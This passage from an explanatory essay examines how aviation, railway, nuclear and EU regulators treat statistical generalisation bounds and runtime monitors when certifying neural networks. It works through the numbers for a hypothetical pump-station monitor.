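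Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, present the results of a second project, which ran from July 2020 to May 2021. In the process they describe, engineers set requirements, collect data to match, train and compare models, and then evaluate the chosen model on a test set that played no part in the training. Afterwards they check that the model performs as well on the computer in the aircraft as it did in the laboratory. The generalisation bound supports the evaluation. Writing $\ell$ for the measure of error, it has the form

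$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim X}\big[\ell(f(x),\hat f(x))\big] < E_{\text{in}}(\hat f,D,\ell)+\varepsilon.$$

Here $X$ is the distribution of inputs in operation, $f(x)$ the correct answer, $\hat f(x)$ the network's answer and $E_{\text{in}}$ the error observed on the data $D$ during development. If the pump company applied this to its abnormal episodes, the left-hand side would be the miss rate, $E_{\text{in}}$ the share of recorded episodes missed, and $\varepsilon$ the added term that the theory sections calculated in several ways. The 2020 report sorted the known ways of calculating $\varepsilon$ into a grid. One group of bounds in it depends on how a network's error changes when its weights are slightly perturbed.

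Such a bound limits only the average error, so Cima and colleagues recommend also checking the error on subsets of the operating conditions. This quickly uses up a small sample, as do separate limits for each kind of fault. The team also warns that evaluating several models on the same test set can invalidate the guarantee.

Consecutive errors are a further concern. An aircraft's software typically combines the network's outputs on successive camera images, so it can smooth out an isolated error. But if the aircraft flies into conditions that were rare in the training data, the network may be wrong on many images in a row. Smoothing does not help then, and an average error over all images does not show that the errors were consecutive.

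The bound also requires the development data and the operational data to be independent draws from the same distribution. To check this, engineers can list the conditions that matter, such as altitude or time of day, and compare how often each occurs in the data with how often it should occur in service. Cima and colleagues recount an often-told story about a detector of military tanks that recognised only the time of day at which the photographs were taken. Counting the photographs with and without tanks at each hour would have revealed the flaw. The pump company would fail a similar check before calculating any bound, because its seven months of normal hours leave out at least one season.

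Failing the check shows that the data are wrong, but passing it is weaker evidence that they are right, because data with correct altitudes can still be wrong in a way nobody listed.

Daedalean had a commercial interest in the outcome, since it was developing the system that served as the main example. Under the report's disclaimer, its contents are not binding advice and create no expectation about future certification or approval. According to EASA's web page for the report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a new version in January 2024 added only an appendix on graphics processors, which had been withheld for confidentiality.

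### How much credit a monitor gets

Adding a monitor and a fallback might let an applicant avoid proving anything about the network. In 2017 ASTM International, a standards organisation, published a standard for drones based on this approach, which resembles the Simplex architecture. The complex controller does not have to meet a high standard of development if the monitor, the fallback and the switch between controllers all do. Cima and colleagues note that EASA did not recognise the standard as an acceptable means of compliance, so an applicant could not rely on it to show that an aircraft meets EASA's rules.

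They accept that the arrangement can work in some cases but reject it as a general alternative to guarantees for the network. One reason is that a safe recovery may be hard to define. A taxiing aircraft can brake to a stop, but stopping on a runway can be dangerous. A monitor may also need to be as complex as the system it monitors to recognise danger. In that case, they argue, engineers would probably get a more reliable system by putting the complexity into the monitored function itself. Finally, even a perfect monitor only detects failures, so a network that fails often would still not do its job.

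The first objection is weaker at the pump station because the fallback there is a level switch with a simple task. The second applies fully because the company wants the monitor to catch dangers that no written limit describes.

Cima and colleagues still give monitoring an essential role, which is to detect inputs unlike those in the development data. They point out that this detector needs a statistical analysis of its own, much like the network's. An invented example shows why. Suppose a network errs on 1% of ordinary inputs and on every unusual one, 5% of inputs are unusual, and the detector misses a fifth of those. The rate of undetected errors is then

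$$0.95\times 0.01+0.05\times 0.2=1.95\%,$$

and the detector's misses account for about half of it. Engineers can measure the 1% on a test set. The miss rate of 20% is much harder to establish, because a representative sample of unusual inputs would have to include ones that nobody has seen. This is the difficulty that Fang and colleagues' theorems describe for detectors that learn from normal data alone.

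The report discusses a taxiing system in which three checks could stop the aircraft. One compared the aircraft's position with the safety margins, another compared the taxiing network with a conventional vision program, and the third was an anomaly detector that used a neural network to flag unusual images. The engineers did not treat the anomaly detector as a trusted component or use it to enforce safety.

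Cima and colleagues conclude that the network, the software that combines its answers and the detector of unusual inputs should together meet a high level of assurance, and that adding an outside monitor cannot lower that level. They leave ways of giving credit for such monitors to future work. They also advise keeping the learned part as small as possible. Their network processes single images and conventional software does the rest, whereas in an "end-to-end" design a network turns camera images directly into rudder movements. Meta's cooling policy is closer to the end-to-end design.

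### From research reports to guidance

EASA used findings from both projects in its first machine learning guidance, published for consultation in April 2021. The second issue, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people and systems that work with them as a team. Its objectives for applicants include providing quantifiable generalisation bounds, the kind calculated in the theory sections, and verifying them on the test data. But the guidance is a concept paper, not a regulation, and it doesn't specify how low the bounds must be.

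EASA also commissioned a research project, MLEAP, on how applicants could meet such objectives. A consortium of Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis wrote the final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024). Like the earlier reports, this one has a disclaimer that it expresses the consortium's opinion and does not bind EASA.

The MLEAP consortium updated the 2020 grid of bounds with newer methods. It lists misunderstanding of these bounds among the common pitfalls in developing a model, because some measures based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with how well the network generalises. An engineer who used such a measure as the complexity penalty in structural risk minimisation would tend to select the worse network. Stamouli and colleagues' loose bounds still ranked families of models correctly, but the MLEAP result shows that engineers cannot assume this of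 every measure.

The consortium worked on three applications: transcribing air traffic control instructions, finding damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. The transcription system had a target of at most 10% of words wrong, and the damage detector had a target of 95% accuracy. These targets are far less strict than any that a plant's safety calculations produce. The collision-avoidance network has to reproduce a finite lookup table, so engineers can check its output against every entry and do not need a generalisation bound for those entries.

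A bound depends on the assumption that the data represent operation, and the consortium found no method that directly measured how well they do. Every method it tested for completeness and representativeness needed careful interpretation by experts. However precisely the pump company calculated its limit of 4.9%, an assessor would still have to judge whether 60 episodes from thirty years of operation resemble future ones.

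EASA moved from guidance towards rules in November 2025, when it opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a 140-page report with Daedalean on a landing system that uses neural networks, according to AVweb (2022). FAA staff had flown on test flights in Florida the year before. Like the EASA projects, this was joint research, and the report did not constitute approval of the system.

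### Putting the bound into the hazard rate

Regulators could treat a bound as one piece of evidence that a model was developed well, or they could use it to calculate how often harm will occur. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, argue for the second. Railway engineers already set a tolerable hazard rate for a system, and the hardware has to stay within it. Kaindl and Kramer want to include the learned part in the same calculation, using the upper limit on its error rate instead of the rate measured in tests.

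They describe their paper as a vision and report no experiment. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Prepare the data and train the classifier.
2. Estimate the error rate in controlled experiments and determine a generalisation bound.
3. If the bound is too high, return to the first step with more data. Otherwise stop.

Vapnik's limit on the miss rate is 81% for a nine-feature rule that missed none of the pump company's 60 episodes. With two abnormal episodes a year, the hazard rate is therefore at most $1.8\times10^{-4}$ an hour, about 18 times the highest rate allowed at safety integrity level 1. The framework allows this calculation, but the result is too high to be useful.

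The third step also needs a correction, because the company stops as soon as it gets a result it likes. If each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a false limit, the chance of at least one false limit in ten attempts can be as high as 50%. A simple correction is to allow a 2.5% chance of a false limit on the first attempt, 1.25% on the second, and so on, halving each time, so that the total never exceeds 5%. If the company tests each new monitor on fresh abnormal episodes, the fifth monitor must then detect 126 episodes without a miss, rather than 59, to prove a miss rate of at most 5%.

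Kaindl and Kramer themselves raise a related problem. The bound assumes that the training data have the same distribution as the data met in operation, but they want engineers to add unusual cases and near misses, which changes the training distribution. They call the procedure a heuristic use of statistical theory and consider it more reliable than working with measured errors alone. It may be, but using the bound heuristically does not prove a hazard rate.

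They also suggest defining an "applicability domain", a concept from chemical risk assessment, within which the classifier must keep its false alarms and misses below set limits. Outside it, the classifier would give no result. Another suggestion is to specify different error rates for different circumstances, much as hardware fails at different rates at different temperatures. For the pump company this would mean separate limits for heatwaves and ordinary weather, but 12 heatwave episodes cannot support a limit below 22%.

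### The objection from sample size

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) was written by engineers from Airbus, Renault, Thales, the French railway SNCF and other companies. They agree with Kaindl and Kramer that probabilities belong in the assessment. Existing software standards address only systematic errors, meaning faults that a change of design can remove. Learned software also makes random errors, so they argue that these standards do not apply to it as they stand. They propose that the specification should include an acceptable error rate, as it does for hardware.

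They differ on whether anyone can calculate the rate. They write that most historical bounds are too large at practical sample sizes to explain why deep networks perform well. Their example uses a simplified form of the VC bound, in which the added term is roughly $\sqrt{h/n}$ for a model with VC dimension $h$ and $n$ examples. A model with a VC dimension of $10^5$, which they consider typical of deep learning, needs about $10^{15}$ examples to reduce that term to $10^{-5}$.

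That target is very strict and the model is large, but a smaller model and a looser target would not help the pump company either. Delseny and colleagues also mention a network with ten inputs and two layers of 12 units. It has 301 parameters, which they take as its VC dimension. A network of that size could monitor a pump, but by the same formula it would need about 120,000 abnormal episodes to bring the added term down to 5%. The true requirement may be higher, because a neural network's VC dimension can exceed its number of parameters.

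Delseny and colleagues conclude that there is currently no way to link errors on a data set to errors in reality. This is too strong if they mean sampling alone. Their example is a pedestrian detector that misses one pedestrian in a million test cases, and they ask how close this is to its performance on the road. If the detector was frozen before the test and the cases are independent draws from the traffic it will meet, the binomial calculation gives an upper limit of 4.7 misses per million at 95% confidence. But this limit still depends on the assumption about future traffic, and their pessimism about that is justified.

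Their conversion from errors per case to failures per hour, like the hazard-rate formula, depends on how often cases arise. A car that misses one obstacle in a thousand has 0.06 failures an hour in a city where it meets one obstacle a minute, but 0.001 in the countryside where it meets one an hour.

The two papers disagree less than they first appear to. Kaindl and Kramer acknowledge that the bounds available in 2020 were still wrong by orders of magnitude, but expected better ones soon. Bounds have since improved for networks trained on plentiful data, but this barely helps a monitor with only 60 abnormal episodes.

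Delseny and colleagues favour surrounding a learned component with simpler programs that detect and limit dangerous behaviour. These programs could compare the inputs in operation with those seen in training, or check whether the network's internal activity forms a pattern that never occurred during training. They describe both methods as research topics and say nobody can guarantee that either is reliable. They think the problem can sometimes be solved by having a conventional program enforce safety while the learned one improves performance.

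Their analysis excludes reinforcement learning and covers only models trained on labelled examples and frozen before use. The pump company's monitor could fit that description, but a controller trained by reinforcement learning, such as Meta's, does not.

### A bound of 323%

Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) surveyed methods of calculating bounds while developing guidelines for machine learning quality. Its *Technical Report on Machine Learning Quality Evaluation and Improvement* (2022) finds that most bounds based on VC dimension, Rademacher complexity or structural risk minimisation exceed 100%. AIST's own example is a small network with 64 hidden units, trained on 54,000 images to recognise handwritten digits. The PAC-Bayes bound for this network depends on how much random noise the weights can tolerate. At a noise level that raised the training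 error to 10%, the upper limit on the error rate was 323%.

The added term was about 313 percentage points. It shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of images, so reducing it to 10 points would take about 53 million images if the weights stayed the same size.

Some of the looseness comes from the choice of formula. The VC bound that AIST quotes has an added term of $144\sqrt{h/n}$. For the pump company's nine-feature rule and 5,000 normal hours, that term is about 640%. Vapnik's version gives 13% for the same rule and data. With the looser formula, the company would need nearly 24 years of normal hours before the limit on false alarms fell below 100%. A regulator who asks for "a generalisation bound" without naming one could receive very different numbers for the same monitor.

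Other methods in the survey give lower limits under extra conditions. One applies when a model depends on only $k$ of its $m$ training examples and makes no errors on the rest. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its error rate is then at most

$$\frac{8k}{m}\ln\frac{m}{\delta}.$$

A pump monitor that depended on ten of the 5,000 normal hours would have a false-alarm rate of at most 18% at 95% confidence. Even if a monitor depended on only one of the 60 abnormal episodes, the upper limit on its miss rate would be 95%.

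AIST considers bounds above 100% useful for comparing models, but not for judging a single model. For example, it suggests comparing how much noise each network tolerates before its training error reaches a fixed level. Kaindl and Kramer cite a large experimental comparison in which measures of this type predicted performance best and many measures based on weight size or output margins failed. This result fits the MLEAP warning. In 2022 AIST expected that bounds might become one measure of performance within a few years.

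AIST surveyed methods of detecting changes in the data after installation. Most of them need new cases to be labelled with the correct answer, so the report recommends methods that need few labels or none, which would suit the pump company.

### Power, water and nuclear plants

The numerical bands of IEC 61508 apply to a whole safety function. For the software, as Kaindl and Kramer point out, the standard requires engineers to follow a development process whose strictness depends on the safety integrity level, but not to calculate a probability of failure. At level 2 and above, the standard's tables recommend against using artificial intelligence to correct faults.

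An informative appendix does let a company argue statistically, from a record of successful operation, that existing software built for level 1 is also good enough for level 2. The record counts only if the program has stayed exactly the same, so retraining a monitor or moving its threshold would mean starting the record again from zero. With two abnormal episodes a year, only a company that pools records from many stations and leaves the monitor unchanged for years could use this argument.

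ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and artificial intelligence published in 2024, sorts AI technologies by how far existing safety standards can be applied to them. It also describes arrangements in which a conventional function keeps AI-controlled equipment safe. That function resembles the pump station's level switch more than its learned monitor. Because it is a technical report, TR 5469 only provides information and does not require an error bound.

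Nuclear regulators in Canada, Britain and the United States issued a joint paper in 2024 on developing AI systems for nuclear applications. It gives principles on matters such as system design, human oversight and management over the system's lifetime, and classifies AI systems by their autonomy and the consequences of failure. It sets no numerical limit on a model's error. In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in other countries also published principles for using AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that run physical plants. These voluntary principles include continued testing, human oversight and a safe way to fail, but no required error rate.

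The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring statistics. As adopted in 2024, it treats an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The preamble lists systems that monitor water pressure as an example of such components, so the pump company's monitor would probably count. It is less clear whether the learned controller would, because the Act's definition includes components whose failure endangers health or safety, but the preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as ones that protect it without being necessary for it to function.

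Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, a provider will have to test its system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen beforehand and suited to the system's purpose. It will also have to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, keep automatic logs, allow for human oversight and monitor performance after the sale. The Act leaves the thresholds to the provider and specifies no confidence level. The company could offer the 4.9% limit as evidence, but the Act does not require it to report more than the raw result of 60 episodes caught out of 60.

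The logs could eventually supply the operating records missing from the public accounts of Meta, Google and K-water, but the Act does not require providers to publish them. For infrastructure, the Act also lets providers assess their own compliance without an outside certification body, and has them register their systems with national authorities instead of in the EU's database. An authority could therefore accept a monitor of a learned controller based on a statistical bound without any public record of the decision, and it is impossible to tell from public records whether any authority has done so.
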